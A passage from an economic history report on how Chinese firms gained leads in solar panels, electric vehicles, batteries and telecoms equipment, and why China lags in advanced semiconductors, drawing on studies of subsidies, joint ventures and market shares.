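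Patenting by solar firms rose by about 64%, from 13.1 to 21.5 patents a year in the average city. The increase was similar when the economists weighted patents by later citations, which makes it less likely that firms were filing worthless ones. The number of solar firms rose by about a fifth, and revenue, production capacity and exports rose much more. The effects lasted at least 13 years. Production subsidies had large effects even without research money, while installation subsidies had no clear effect on local manufacturers, since a city could buy its panels elsewhere. Patenting also rose in neighbouring cities, so the subsidised cities did not merely take business from them.

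To estimate the national effect, the economists built a model of the industry and ran it without the subsidies. They estimate that the subsidies accounted for 45% of the growth in innovation, 38% of the growth in revenue and half of the fall in prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, not counting cleaner air or lower carbon emissions.

In the model, prices halve between 2006 and 2020 with the subsidies and fall by a quarter without them, so the subsidies leave the price a third lower than it would otherwise have been. Actual prices fell by 91%, equivalent to about six successive cuts of a third. The model therefore reproduces only a small part of the global price decline, although Banares-Sanchez and colleagues wrote in a 2026 summary that the policies explain about half of it. The local results are stronger evidence because they depend on fewer assumptions.

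### Did subsidy buy the lead?

ITIF attributes the collapse in panel prices to Chinese subsidies. Nahm (2023) also gives the main role to government, but specifically to local governments, which invested in manufacturing capacity and later arranged cheap loans from state banks. Hopkins, in *The Rise of the Chinese Solar Photovoltaic Industry*, puts more weight on exports to Europe, improvements in the manufacturing process and the move into earlier stages of production.

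Green rejects the subsidy explanation, largely because the subsidies came late. He cites the Tsinghua researchers' finding that targeted local subsidies began only after 2007 and that Beijing gave private solar firms no direct financial support before 2009. When Chinese banks offered more than $40 billion in credit in 2010, the companies used little of it. Manufacturers in eastern Germany could receive cash grants worth 35% of their capital costs. Chinese firms had other advantages. For example, they could build a factory in months, partly because officials enforced environmental rules loosely, while foreign competitors needed up to three years.

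The dates support Green's account of how the lead began. The earliest subsidy that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues found is from 2007, when China was already overtaking Japan. Wuxi's help in 2001 was very important to Suntech, but $6 million is too little to explain the rise of a world industry. Green's case is weaker after 2008, because subsidies clearly enlarged the industry and state loans kept some of it alive. The two explanations also overlap. Production subsidies increased patents for process improvements, which suggests that the money worked partly by giving firms more production to learn from.

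On either account, the early industry depended on foreign science, machines, customers and capital. Solar is therefore good evidence that Chinese firms can overtake rivals who are still improving, but it provides no evidence that they would have built the industry without this foreign support.

### Efficiency records and overcapacity

The technical lead came much later than the market lead. In 2008 Suntech spent 0.8% of its revenue on research, against 2% at the German cell maker Q-Cells, and only 1% of Chinese solar patents had also been filed abroad, compared with 15% of German ones. Solar cells are usually judged by their efficiency, the share of the sunlight's energy that they turn into electricity. Chinese researchers and firms held none of the world records for efficiency before 2005, but they won almost half on average from 2021 to 2025, according to the 2026 summary by Banares-Sanchez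 and colleagues. By this measure, Chinese firms needed about twenty years from Suntech's first line to reach the technical frontier. Measured by who could make adequate panels most cheaply, they probably reached it a decade earlier.

Gluts have continued since the shake-out that ruined Suntech. In *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (November 2025), the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, described overcapacity as a consistent result of Chinese industrial policy. Firms compete for a market that subsidies have enlarged, cut their costs, and then repeatedly cut their prices. The commission considers this practice unfair to foreign producers, but finds that the surviving companies are usually highly competitive abroad.

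## How did China take the lead in electric vehicles and batteries?

For about forty years, China let foreign carmakers into its market in exchange for sharing their technology, a bargain that later worked for trains. Chinese cars improved a great deal, but no Chinese company came to lead the world in petrol cars. In electric cars, Chinese firms passed their foreign rivals within about fifteen years of the first city trials. The petrol and electric car industries had the same government and many of the same buyers and suppliers, so comparing them is a better test of how much the technology itself mattered than comparing trains with solar panels.

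### Joint ventures for petrol cars

China built only 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978. Officials got the idea of joint ventures that year from a visiting General Motors delegation, according to *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2024). The foreign company would provide know-how and car models, and the Chinese partner factories and workers. American Motors formed the first venture in Beijing in 1983, and Volkswagen followed in Shanghai in 1984.

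Foreign carmakers transferred little technology to China at first. China charged a tariff of around 250% on imported cars, so they shipped the cars as kits for Chinese workers to assemble. In 1994 the government banned the kits, required local parts and research centres, and capped foreign ownership of joint ventures at 50%. The Chinese partner was always a state-owned company.

To find out what Chinese carmakers learned from their foreign partners, Bai and colleagues used surveys of new-car owners covering nearly every model made in China from 2001 to 2014. They checked whether a Chinese company's own cars were good at the same things as its foreign partner's, rather than comparing companies with and without foreign partners, because those two groups differed in other ways. BMW, known for its engines, had a venture with Brilliance, and Toyota, known for fuel economy, had one with FAW. If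 knowledge passed through the partnerships, Brilliance's own models should have had relatively good engines and FAW's relatively low fuel use.

The economists found this pattern across the industry, but it was weak. Partnership accounted for 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' own cars. That figure excludes anything the whole industry learned from having foreign carmakers in the country. They also found signs that shared parts suppliers and engineers who changed jobs spread knowledge to companies without foreign partners.

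By 2014 the Chinese partners' own brands were nearly as reliable as joint-venture cars. At the start of the period, owners reported 485 faults per 100 cars from the partners' brands, against 276 for joint-venture cars. By 2014 the figures were 123 and 95. But the joint ventures still dominated the market, and the partners had been slow to launch their own brands. SAIC, Volkswagen's partner in Shanghai, launched Roewe only in 2006.

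The partners had little reason to hurry. The car ventures sold Volkswagens and Toyotas, and a state-owned partner could collect at least half the profit without designing a car. The railway ministry, by contrast, had insisted that its trains carry a Chinese manufacturer's brand. It could also order Chinese trains for the whole country, whereas millions of households decided whether to buy a Roewe or a Volkswagen.

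### What the electric motor changed

Electric cars don't need petrol engines or the gearboxes that go with them, which rely on decades of accumulated engineering knowledge, much of it tacit. *The Chinese EV Dilemma* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the switch to electric motors radically lowered the technical barrier for new carmakers. Xiaomi, best known for its phones, launched its first car in March 2024 and reportedly took over 100,000 orders within a day.

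Established carmakers were also slow to compete. Mazzocco (2023) told a US congressional commission that many of them had dismissed electric cars until recently, while Chinese companies quickly saw a chance to leapfrog them by adopting the new technology without first mastering the old one. Carmakers that mainly sell combustion cars still make only about 55% of electric car sales, compared with about 98% of combustion car sales, according to the International Energy Agency's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026).

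The battery is the difficult and expensive part of an electric car, and some Chinese firms already had experience making batteries. BYD began in 1995 as a battery maker and moved into cars later. CATL, now the world's largest maker of car batteries, grew out of a company that made batteries for phones and other electronics.

The companies that broke through were therefore mostly outsiders. CSIS credits the recent progress to independent private firms such as BYD, Geely, NIO and Xpeng rather than to the joint ventures. The switch to electric motors explains why Volkswagen and Toyota lost their advantage, but not why China took the lead in batteries. Panasonic of Japan and LG and Samsung of South Korea were at least as good at batteries as BYD and CATL. They could have supplied the new industry, and government policy had a lot to do with why they didn't.

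### From a research programme to a mass market

The state's involvement began with research. Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, urged Beijing to develop electric vehicles because China had little hope of catching up in petrol engines. The science ministry made them a national research project in 2001 and put him in charge. He became science minister in 2007. In 2009 the government began subsidising electric fleets in selected cities, mainly buses, taxis and official vehicles, and it later offered rebates to private buyers.

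Beijing had committed itself to electric cars before any foreign company had shown that many people would buy one, since mass-market models went on sale around the world only in 2010. The case of electric cars therefore supports the independence prediction more than trains or solar panels do. But the support is limited, because foreign companies had developed the lithium-ion battery and Chinese sales stayed small for years. BYD sold 69,222 electric and plug-in vehicles in 2015, by which time Tesla had made electric cars desirable.

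The generous rebates also attracted cheats. In 2016 the finance ministry named five manufacturers that had improperly claimed about 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million), some of it for vehicles they had never finished building. The government tightened its checks and kept reducing the rebates, but did not end them until the end of 2022.

Some evidence suggests that such money produces new technology as well as sales. *Industrial Policies and Innovation* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a study of the global car industry, found that a 10% increase in the electric-vehicle incentives a company received was associated with about 4% more electric-vehicle innovation. It found no such effect on petrol technology.

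### The battery supplier list

From January 2016 to June 2019, a car qualified for a Chinese subsidy only if its battery came from an approved supplier, and every approved supplier was Chinese. A carmaker could still buy from LG or Panasonic, but its customers would lose the subsidy. The share of electric models sold in China that used Chinese batteries rose from under 70% in 2016 to nearly 90% in 2019.

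In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied what this protection achieved. They set out to measure how much battery makers learn by doing, the effect behind the learning curve in solar panels. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the economists worked backwards from the prices of electric cars in 13 countries, which had about 95% of world sales between 2013 and 2020. Each price covers the battery and the rest of the car, plus the battery maker's and carmaker's margins. To isolate the battery's cost, the economists estimated each carmaker's margin from how buyers responded to prices, and the battery makers' margins from a model of how they bargain with carmakers.

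Another problem was that companies with low costs sell more batteries, so experience and low costs would go together even if nobody had learned anything. Barwick and colleagues therefore relied on differences in experience that came from government decisions. A supplier gained experience faster if its batteries happened to be in cars that governments subsidised heavily, or if it was on the Chinese list.

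SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford University summary of the study, gives the revised results. Each time a supplier doubled its cumulative output, its costs fell by 9.2%, so three doublings would cut them by about a quarter. This kind of learning explains 42% of the fall in battery costs over the period, and technical progress across the industry explains another 34%. The 9.2% isn't directly comparable with the 28% per doubling for solar panels, because the solar figure also includes everything else that lowered prices.

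Learning also made subsidies more effective. In the model, subsidies without learning raise electric car sales in the 13 countries by 0.83 million over the period, and learning without subsidies raises them by 2.83 million. Together they add 6.06 million, compared with 3.66 million for the sum of their separate effects. Subsidised sales give battery makers experience, which lowers prices and attracts more buyers.

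The list directed this experience to BYD and CATL. It moved production from Japanese and Korean suppliers to Chinese ones that were then less efficient, which cost Europe, Japan, South Korea and North America an estimated $7.64 billion. Chinese drivers also paid more for cars. China still gained overall because its battery makers were at a stage where their costs fell quickly with experience. If the government had introduced the list five years later, the loss to Chinese consumers would have outweighed the gain to battery makers, according to the model.

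These estimates depend on many modelling steps. An earlier version of the paper estimated a learning rate of 7.5% and foreign losses of $5.88 billion, though it reached the same conclusions about the list. Markets where the list didn't apply provide simpler evidence. Almost no electric models sold outside China had Chinese batteries in 2016, but 11% did in 2020. By 2023, CATL alone had 43.1% of the Chinese market and 36.8% of the world market, according to CSIS.

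### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla delivered the first cars from its Shanghai factory at the end of 2019, about a year after starting construction. China had removed its cap on foreign ownership of electric carmakers in 2018, four years before it did so for other passenger carmakers. This let Tesla own the factory outright, with no Chinese partner to teach.

Chinese industry still benefited from Tesla's factory. Local governments worked with Tesla to find suppliers in China and train local staff, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Made in China 2025* (2025). A supplier that learns to meet Tesla's standards can also sell to BYD, and engineers can change employers. Knowledge seems to have spread from the petrol-car ventures in the same ways. By 2019, however, China had private electric carmakers with a strong incentive to use what they learned, whereas the state-owned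 partners in the earlier ventures had been able to rely on income from foreign brands.

### Passing Tesla

China's entry into electric cars can reasonably be dated to the city trials of 2009. Chinese brands probably supplied most of the home market from the start, since China imported few electric cars and the joint ventures were slow to make them. By 2024 their share was roughly 91%, above the 80% target in Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015.

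China became the largest market for electric cars in 2015, and its firms probably became the world's largest sellers at about the same time. As with trains, this lead came from customers at home, whom the government subsidised. Sales by individual companies are a harder test. BYD has led the world since 2022 if plug-in hybrids, which also have a petrol engine, are included (Dou, 2026, *China's BYD Overtakes Tesla to Become World's Top Pure EV Seller*). In cars that run on batteries alone, Tesla still narrowly led in 2024, with 1.79 million sales to BYD's 1.76 million. In 2025 BYD sold almost 2.26 million and Tesla 1.64 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Tesla Loses EV Crown to BYD After Second Annual Sales Drop*). BYD would have passed Tesla even if Tesla's sales had not fallen.

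Figures for 2025 in the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) show how far the lead extends:

| Measure, 2025 | China |
|---|---|
| Share of world electric car sales, by Chinese carmakers | 60% |
| Share of world electric car production, in China | Nearly 75% |
| Share of world battery cell production, in China | Over 80% |
| Electric cars exported from China | Over 2.5 million, double the 2024 figure |

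European and North American carmakers each had about 15% of world sales. Production and export figures include cars that foreign companies such as Tesla build in China, so the 60% is the best measure of how Chinese firms are doing. They have also begun to win customers in other countries. Outside China, Europe and the United States, imports from China made up 55% of electric car sales in 2025, up from less than 5% five years earlier. In the first half of 2026, China's electric car exports grew by over 120% from a year earlier and made up more than 45% of its car exports.

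### Technology flows the other way

The best evidence of a technical lead is that foreign carmakers now pay for Chinese technology. Volkswagen came to Shanghai in 1984 to provide know-how. In July 2023 it agreed to invest about $700 million in Xpeng, a private Chinese company less than ten years old, for a stake of roughly 5%. The two companies planned to develop electric models for the Chinese market using Xpeng's technology, and later extended the deal to the electronic systems that control Volkswagen's own cars in China.

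Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, agreed in October 2023 to pay about €1.5 billion for around a fifth of Leapmotor. The companies also set up a joint venture, 51% owned by Stellantis, to build and sell Leapmotor cars outside China. Stellantis gained cheap electric models and Leapmotor gained dealers abroad, so this deal is weaker evidence than Volkswagen's that Chinese carmakers had better technology.

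These deals are consistent with Chinese firms having a technical lead by about 2023, roughly fourteen years after the city trials. CSIS judged in 2024 that Chinese firms had moved ahead in electric vehicles. But the IEA puts Chinese production costs about 35% below those in advanced economies, and low cost was part of the attraction. Volkswagen also needed models for Chinese buyers quickly, so it may have bought technology to save time even if it could have developed its own.

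### What it cost

CSIS estimates that the Chinese government gave the electric vehicle industry $230.9 billion in support from 2009 to 2023. A sales tax exemption accounted for $117.6 billion, about half, and buyers' rebates for $65.7 billion, according to *China's EV Sector*, slides by the main researcher, Kennedy. The rest went to research, government purchases and charging points.

The total could be too high or too low. Chinese tax authorities put the exemption for 2023 at $17.2 billion, less than half the CSIS estimate for that year. But the total leaves out cheap land and credit, support for battery makers, and investments by local governments. CATL alone reported $809.2 million in subsidies in 2023, and the city of Hefei put 5 billion yuan into NIO in 2020, when the carmaker was short of cash. Support per vehicle fell from $13,860 in 2018 to just under $4,800 in 2023, less than the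 $7,500 tax credit then available to some American buyers.

Spending on this scale could also explain China's lead. China helped its petrol car makers for decades too, through high tariffs and joint-venture rules, but that help protected companies that relied on foreign designs. Electric car subsidies went to any company that could sell a qualifying vehicle, including private newcomers. Nobody knows what $230 billion on the same terms would have done for Chinese petrol cars, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the technology from that of the money. Xing, Liu and Zhang credit both policy and competition, and argue that each made the other more effective.

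The money also created too many carmakers. CSIS counted about 200 in 2024, very few of them profitable, and they have fought a long price war. WM Motor, once a leading start-up, sought protection from its creditors in 2023, and the company behind the Neta brand entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2025. Many other weak firms survive because local governments keep supporting them. Kennedy thinks this results more from an inefficient system, in which subsidies spread too widely and last too long, than from a plan to dominate the world market.

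Even BYD, the winner, is under pressure. Its sales grew more slowly in 2025 than at any time in the previous five years (Ang, 2026). Figures in Nation Thailand's *BYD’s 2025 global sales top 4.55 million as EV volumes surpass Tesla* (2026) imply that BYD's sales in China fell by about 8.5%, while its sales elsewhere more than doubled to 1.05 million. The whole Chinese car market shrank by over 20% in the first half of 2026, and exports made up for only part of that fall. Exports of electric cars grew enough to offset the drop in electric sales at home, but according to the IEA, more than a million of the electric cars shipped abroad over the previous 18 months had not yet been registered as sold.

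## How did Chinese firms take the lead in telecommunications equipment?

China used joint ventures to obtain telephone technology at about the same time as it used them for cars. The first, Shanghai Bell, was set up in 1983 with a Belgian partner to make telephone exchanges, the machines that connect one caller's line to another's. By 2000 it was the world's largest supplier of exchanges, according to *China's Development Path* (Li and Lazonick, 2022). But Huawei and ZTE, the companies that came to lead the industry, did not partner with a foreign manufacturer.

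Policy helps explain why newcomers did better in telephones than in petrol cars. The government protected its state-owned carmakers for decades, but it needed telephones so urgently that it removed most barriers to new equipment makers during the 1980s. Until 1998, local telephone operators also chose their own suppliers, and having many small buyers gave start-ups a chance to make their first sales. The railway ministry, by contrast, could demand technology because it was the only buyer.

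### The HJD-04

A digital exchange is essentially a computer that routes calls, and foreign manufacturers built much of the technology into specialised chips. Datang, a state-owned company with direct government support, tried to reverse-engineer it and failed. In 1991 a small state-owned firm, Julong, succeeded with the HJD-04 exchange. *Switching systems and switching software development in China* (Chen, Yan and Li, 1993) described it as a medium-sized system for 30,000 lines.

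Li and Lazonick credit Julong's engineers, some of whom had worked on mainframe computers for the military, with understanding what the chips did and reproducing it with simpler parts. *Knowledge diffusion, market segmentation and technological catch-up* (Mu and Lee, 2005) gives Shanghai Bell a larger role. In its account, knowledge of digital switching spread from the joint venture to the research group behind the HJD-04 and to Huawei.

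These explanations are compatible. Shanghai Bell had brought digital exchanges to China years before, so Julong's engineers knew what a working one had to do. Their success shows that Chinese engineers could redesign a foreign product without a licence, but it is little evidence of whether they would have developed a digital exchange with no foreign example.

Knowledge also spread when engineers changed jobs. Many engineers trained at Shanghai Bell later joined Huawei and ZTE, and in the late 1990s Huawei hired half the testing engineers from a joint venture between the American company Lucent and a partner in Qingdao. The car industry's joint ventures also trained engineers who later left, but telephone engineers had ambitious Chinese employers to join much earlier than car engineers did.

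### Starting in the countryside

Ren Zhengfei and five others founded Huawei in 1987 with 21,000 yuan of savings, less than $6,000 at the time. The company imported small office telephone exchanges from Hong Kong until Ren decided to design his own, a risk that led the other five founders to leave. ZTE, founded in 1985, had planned to make semiconductors but switched to telephone equipment within a year.

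The HJD-04 encouraged Huawei and ZTE to develop large exchanges of their own, which they launched by 1993. These were much cheaper than imports but not as good. Foreign companies and their joint ventures dominated the urban market, so Huawei and ZTE sold mainly to rural operators. Huawei sent large teams of engineers to remote sites to fix software faults and adapt the machines to local conditions, and so learned what its customers needed.

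Huawei then moved into the cities. According to a company announcement in Light Reading's *Huawei Claims Telephony Bragging Rights*, it launched a high-capacity exchange in 1996 and introduced a version for 100,000 subscribers in Beijing the next year, when Siemens, Shanghai Bell and Nortel dominated that market. By the end of the decade, Huawei and ZTE were the leading Chinese suppliers.

### Starting again in mobile networks

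Success in exchanges did not give Chinese firms the lead in mobile networks. The industry numbers its mobile technologies by generation. The first (1G) carried analogue voice calls, 2G made calls digital and added text messages, 3G brought usable mobile internet, and 4G and 5G made it much faster. China bought its 1G equipment abroad and shut down its 1G networks before any domestic firm entered the business.

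China's first network using GSM, the European 2G standard, opened in 1993 with imported equipment. Huawei began research on GSM in 1995, had a system working in the laboratory two years later and installed it in Inner Mongolia in 1998. *The long march to catch-up* (Li, Capone and Malerba, 2019) describes how foreign companies, having lost ground in telephone exchanges, cut prices and took back control of their joint ventures to slow the spread of knowledge. In the early 2000s, Motorola, Nokia, Ericsson and Siemens still had about 90% of China's GSM market. Even in 2007, Huawei and ZTE together had only 13%, while Ericsson had about 42%.

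So Chinese firms looked for customers abroad, starting in countries their competitors had neglected. Huawei entered Russia in 1996, Latin America in 1997 and Africa in 1998. Ren later recalled that "all the fertile lands had been occupied by Western companies". In November 1999, ZTE won a $225 million contract to supply GSM equipment to a Yugoslav group, according to China Economic Review.

This experience prepared them for 3G. Huawei sold networks based on the European 3G standard to four operators in developing countries before it won its first European contract, with Telfort of the Netherlands, in December 2004. China did not license 3G services until January 2009. That year Huawei and ZTE supplied 53% of the country's 3G network equipment, four times their combined GSM share two years earlier.

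Li and colleagues tested their explanation with a computer simulation. Domestic firms start with weaker technology than foreign firms and compete with them in a demanding urban market and a less demanding "peripheral" one. With settings chosen to fit the history, the domestic firms gradually catch up in the cities as new generations of technology arrive. They fail if the peripheral market is too small to support them at first, or if each new generation makes their earlier experience useless. The economists built the model to reproduce what happened, so it shows that their explanation is coherent, but other explanations might fit the history too.

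### China's own 3G standard

Huawei and ZTE advanced mainly by building better and cheaper equipment to standards that others had written. The government also wanted a Chinese standard, and Datang developed one, TD-SCDMA, which the International Telecommunication Union accepted alongside the European and American ones. The European and American standards used separate frequency bands for sending and receiving, while TD-SCDMA alternated between the two on a single band.

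The TD-SCDMA project was costly, partly because it delayed 3G in China. Japan had launched 3G in 2001, but China waited until 2009, in part so that the standard would be ready. The government then assigned it to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, which had to build a national network with technology that hardly anyone else used. Its competitors could buy equipment and phones made for the world market.

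*TD-SCDMA, LTE-TDD, and China Mobile* (2021) argues that TD-SCDMA failed because of strong government direction and poor coordination among suppliers. Shan and Jolly conclude that leapfrogging, as China attempted with TD-SCDMA, is likely to run into more problems than following an established technological path, as Chinese firms did in GSM.

The effort did have some benefit. The world's operators settled on one 4G standard, LTE, which can use either paired bands or a single band. China Mobile promoted the single-band version and, this time, brought foreign companies into its development. China gained more influence by helping to shape a shared standard than by having its own. TD-SCDMA only weakly supports the independence prediction, because China reached 3G late even with foreign systems to learn from.

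### 4G, 5G and the patent counts

By the start of 4G, Huawei was close to the frontier. In 2009 it and Ericsson built the world's first LTE networks, for the Nordic operator TeliaSonera. China did not license 4G until the end of 2013, so its equipment makers had again gained experience abroad before their home market opened. When commercial 5G began around 2019, Huawei was among the first suppliers and, by many accounts, the best.

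People often support that last claim with counts of standard-essential patents. A patent is standard-essential if every product that follows the standard has to use the patented invention. Every maker of 5G phones needs permission to use the essential 5G patents, and the patents' owners normally promise to license them on fair terms. Li and colleagues report that Huawei said it held about 2% of the essential patents for GSM, 6% for the European 3G standard and 15% for 4G. Huawei has also led most published counts for 5G.

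These counts can overstate a company's position because companies themselves declare which patents are essential, and the standards body doesn't check. Declaring too many has few drawbacks and can strengthen a company's bargaining position in licensing talks. For example, if one company declares 1,000 patents, of which 20% prove essential, and another declares 500, of which 60% do, the first has twice as many declarations but only 200 essential patents to the second's 300. A count also gives a minor signalling detail the same weight as a fundamental invention, and a company can raise its total by splitting one idea into several patents.

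Patent counts can also understate a lead, because they leave out what makes one company's equipment better than another's when both follow the same standard, such as lower power consumption, lighter antennas or more reliable software. Much of the know-how behind these advantages is tacit or a trade secret. Huawei's rise from 2% to 15% is probably good evidence of progress, since its incentive to exaggerate was much the same in each generation. But a narrow lead over Ericsson or Nokia in declared 5G patents would mean little.

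### When Huawei passed Ericsson

China entered the telecommunications equipment industry in 1983 with Shanghai Bell, or in 1991 with the HJD-04 if only Chinese designs count. Chinese firms probably won most of the home market for telephone exchanges by about 2000. They won most of the home market for mobile network equipment in 2009, with 3G.

Huawei took the lead in the world market in 2012 or 2013. Its total revenue passed Ericsson's in the first half of 2012, but by then Huawei also sold many phones. In 2013 the research firm Infonetics ranked Huawei first among network equipment suppliers, Ericsson second and ZTE sixth, on a scorecard that measured more than sales. By 2020 Huawei clearly led, with 31% of the world market for communications infrastructure, compared with 15% each for Ericsson and Nokia and 10% for ZTE.

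The technical lead is harder to date than the other milestones because network equipment has no single measure like a train's speed. A reasonable estimate is about 2019, with 5G. That is 36 years after Shanghai Bell and 28 after the HJD-04, much longer than trains, solar panels or electric cars took. Telecoms fits poorly with Matthews's argument about emerging fields, since Ericsson, Nokia and Motorola were well established and Huawei still passed them, though slowly.

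### Research, credit, prices and copying

Huawei and ZTE put about 10% of their revenue into research and development throughout the 1990s. Shabeer (2026) reports in *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE* that Huawei spent 121.38 billion yuan, or 25.9% of revenue, in the first half of 2026. Much of this now goes to chips and AI. Li and Lazonick think Huawei could invest so heavily because its employees own it, so it has no outside shareholders to satisfy. Lazonick has long criticised stock-market pressure on companies, so this conclusion fits his existing views. ZTE, which listed its shares in 1997, did end up much smaller, but two companies are too few to show that ownership made the difference.

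Chinese firms won their first customers, in rural China and abroad, with low prices. When the chairman of Motorola visited Huawei, he reportedly called its products "good and cheap". Low prices alone would not have been enough in the cities, where operators wanted reliable equipment for heavy traffic and foreign companies were willing to cut prices too. Huawei paid its Chinese engineers far less than Ericsson paid its engineers, which helped it fund research and keep prices low.

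State credit helped later. The state-owned China Development Bank agreed to credit lines of $10 billion in 2004 and $30 billion in 2009, largely for Huawei's foreign customers, though they may not have borrowed the full amounts. The loans would have mattered most to operators in poor countries that could not otherwise have afforded a network. They probably sped up Huawei's expansion, but the company had won its rural market and begun exporting years before the 2004 agreement.

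The best-known accusation of copying came from Cisco, the leading American maker of routers, which direct internet traffic. In January 2003 it sued Huawei in Texas, alleging that Huawei had copied its software and manuals and infringed its patents. Huawei changed parts of the disputed products' source code, as well as their manuals and help screens, which suggests that the complaint was more than a commercial tactic. The companies ended the case in July 2004 without a trial, so no court ruled on how much Huawei had copied.

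Research and low prices explain more of Huawei's lead than copying Cisco does. They worked because rural China and poorer countries bought Huawei's equipment while it was still inferior. Copying could have saved Huawei time in routers, but it doesn't explain how Huawei overtook Ericsson in mobile networks, which were not Cisco's main business. In equipment for companies' internal networks, Cisco still had 41% of the world market in 2020, and Huawei had 10%.

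### What US restrictions did

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to supply it. A year later the government extended its export controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which made Huawei's most advanced phone chips, stopped supplying them.

Huawei's phone business collapsed. In April 2020 the company had briefly passed Samsung to become the world's largest smartphone maker. By the second quarter of 2021, it was no longer among the top five even in China, and it had sold its cheaper brand, Honor, to keep Honor from being hit by the sanctions. Huawei's own phones recovered only after 2023, with advanced chips made in China.

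The network business held up much better. Base stations need far fewer advanced chips than phones do, and operators in China and many other countries kept buying. In the first half of 2025, Huawei had 31% of the world market for telecoms equipment, the same as in 2020, and 21% of the market outside China, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* put its world share for all of 2025 at almost a third. These figures come from the research firm Dell'Oro. The 2020 figure may not cover exactly the same equipment.

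Restrictions still shut Huawei out of valuable markets, but its share outside North America reached a record 41% in 2025 (Signal Integrity Journal, 2026). Dell'Oro attributes this to Huawei's broad product range, its technology and research spending, and its focus on countries where it can still sell. TelecomTV adds that network executives rate Huawei's equipment very highly, though they often avoid saying so on the record.

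China remains essential to Huawei's position. North America and China together made up slightly more than half of the world market in 2025. If Huawei sold almost nothing in North America, its market shares imply that China was between a quarter and a third of the world market and provided roughly half of Huawei's network sales. According to the research firm Omdia, cited in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* (2026), Huawei led the world in 2025 in radio equipment, which connects phones to the network. Ericsson was the largest supplier outside China, so Huawei's lead in radio equipment depends on its home market, as the Chinese lead in trains does.

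TelecomLead's *Telecom Network Market Rebounds to $215.8 bn in 2025* gives Huawei only 17.8% of the market, but that figure comes from MTN Consulting, which measures a much larger market than Dell'Oro does. The article still ranks Huawei first, though it notes that the company's presence has declined in several countries.

Huawei was still the largest telecoms equipment supplier in the first half of 2026, followed by Nokia and Ericsson, and it gained share outside China, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). Competition was closer in radio equipment. ETN's *Radioverkkojen lasku pysähtyi* (2026) reported that Huawei still ranked first in the third quarter, but Ericsson's share over the first nine months was about one percentage point higher than in 2025.

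Huawei's finances were under more strain than its market share. In the first half of 2026, its revenue grew 9.6%, but its net profit fell 36% as research spending rose by a quarter. The Chinese market for network equipment is also shrinking. China's three big operators plan to cut spending on connectivity by 24% in 2026 and raise spending on computing by 40%.

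## Why has China not caught up in advanced semiconductors?

China made its first integrated circuit, or chip, in 1965, seven years after the American engineer Jack Kilby demonstrated his. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) recounts that the Chinese industry was then far ahead of Taiwan's and South Korea's, and no worse than Japan's. Taiwan and South Korea now make the world's most advanced chips, which China still can't make.

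China lost its early position partly through poor organisation. State laboratories did the research and state factories did the manufacturing, usually in different places, so few laboratory results reached production. The Cultural Revolution then stopped most progress for a decade. By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory met its targets. An American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found it making chips 10 to 15 years out of date, and as few as 20–40% of them worked. Suntech later started a solar industry with second-hand machines, but its founders already knew how to run them.

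### Project 908, Project 909 and SMIC

In the 1990s the government concentrated its money on a few companies and told them to learn from foreign partners. Under Project 908 it spent 2 billion yuan on a plant for the state-owned company Huajing, whose main partner was the American firm Lucent. The project took eight years to go from plan to production, and its chips were out of date when they reached the market. The South China Morning Post's *How China is still paying the price for squandering its chance* also attributes the failure to a shortage of skilled people dating from the Cultural Revolution.

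China's cabinet approved Project 909 in March 1996, according to an interview in Semiconductor Digest with the president of Hua Hong, the company in charge. Hua Hong worked with NEC of Japan and began making DRAM, the working memory of computers, on schedule. It met the schedule because NEC copied the layout of an existing plant and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers, so Chinese engineers learned little. When the world DRAM market slumped, the venture lost 700 million yuan in a year.

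The most successful company came from outside these programmes. Richard Chang, a Taiwanese veteran of Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in Shanghai in 2000 with foreign capital. SMIC is a foundry, a factory that makes chips that other companies design. The state helped with tax breaks and bank loans, but SMIC also hired ethnic Chinese engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore, who brought tacit knowledge with them. VerWey credits this approach with keeping SMIC only one to two years behind the leaders for a time, but by 2019 he put Chinese chipmakers at least two generations behind.

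### The chip funds and the 2025 target

In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, as part of a plan to raise $150 billion from central and local sources. State-led investment had passed that total by 2024, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and was about three times what the United States had set aside for chip production in its CHIPS Act.

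China also tried to buy foreign chip technology. The state-backed company Tsinghua Unigroup offered about $23 billion for Micron, the American memory maker, which refused largely because of US regulatory obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's decade-long semiconductor push* reports that officials in Fujian province then set up a new DRAM company, and its Taiwanese partner recruited Micron engineers and told them to bring technical details with them. The partner settled the resulting legal dispute in 2021.

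China's semi-official target for chips was a 50% domestic share of the Chinese market by 2020, and the result was 16.6%. Many accounts cite a target of 70% by 2025, but the commission traces that number to a goal for basic components and materials across the whole economy. The commission expected the domestic share of chips to reach about 30% by the end of 2025, well short of either target. An AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025) gives a higher figure of 50%. Such figures depend heavily on whether they include foreign-owned factories in China.

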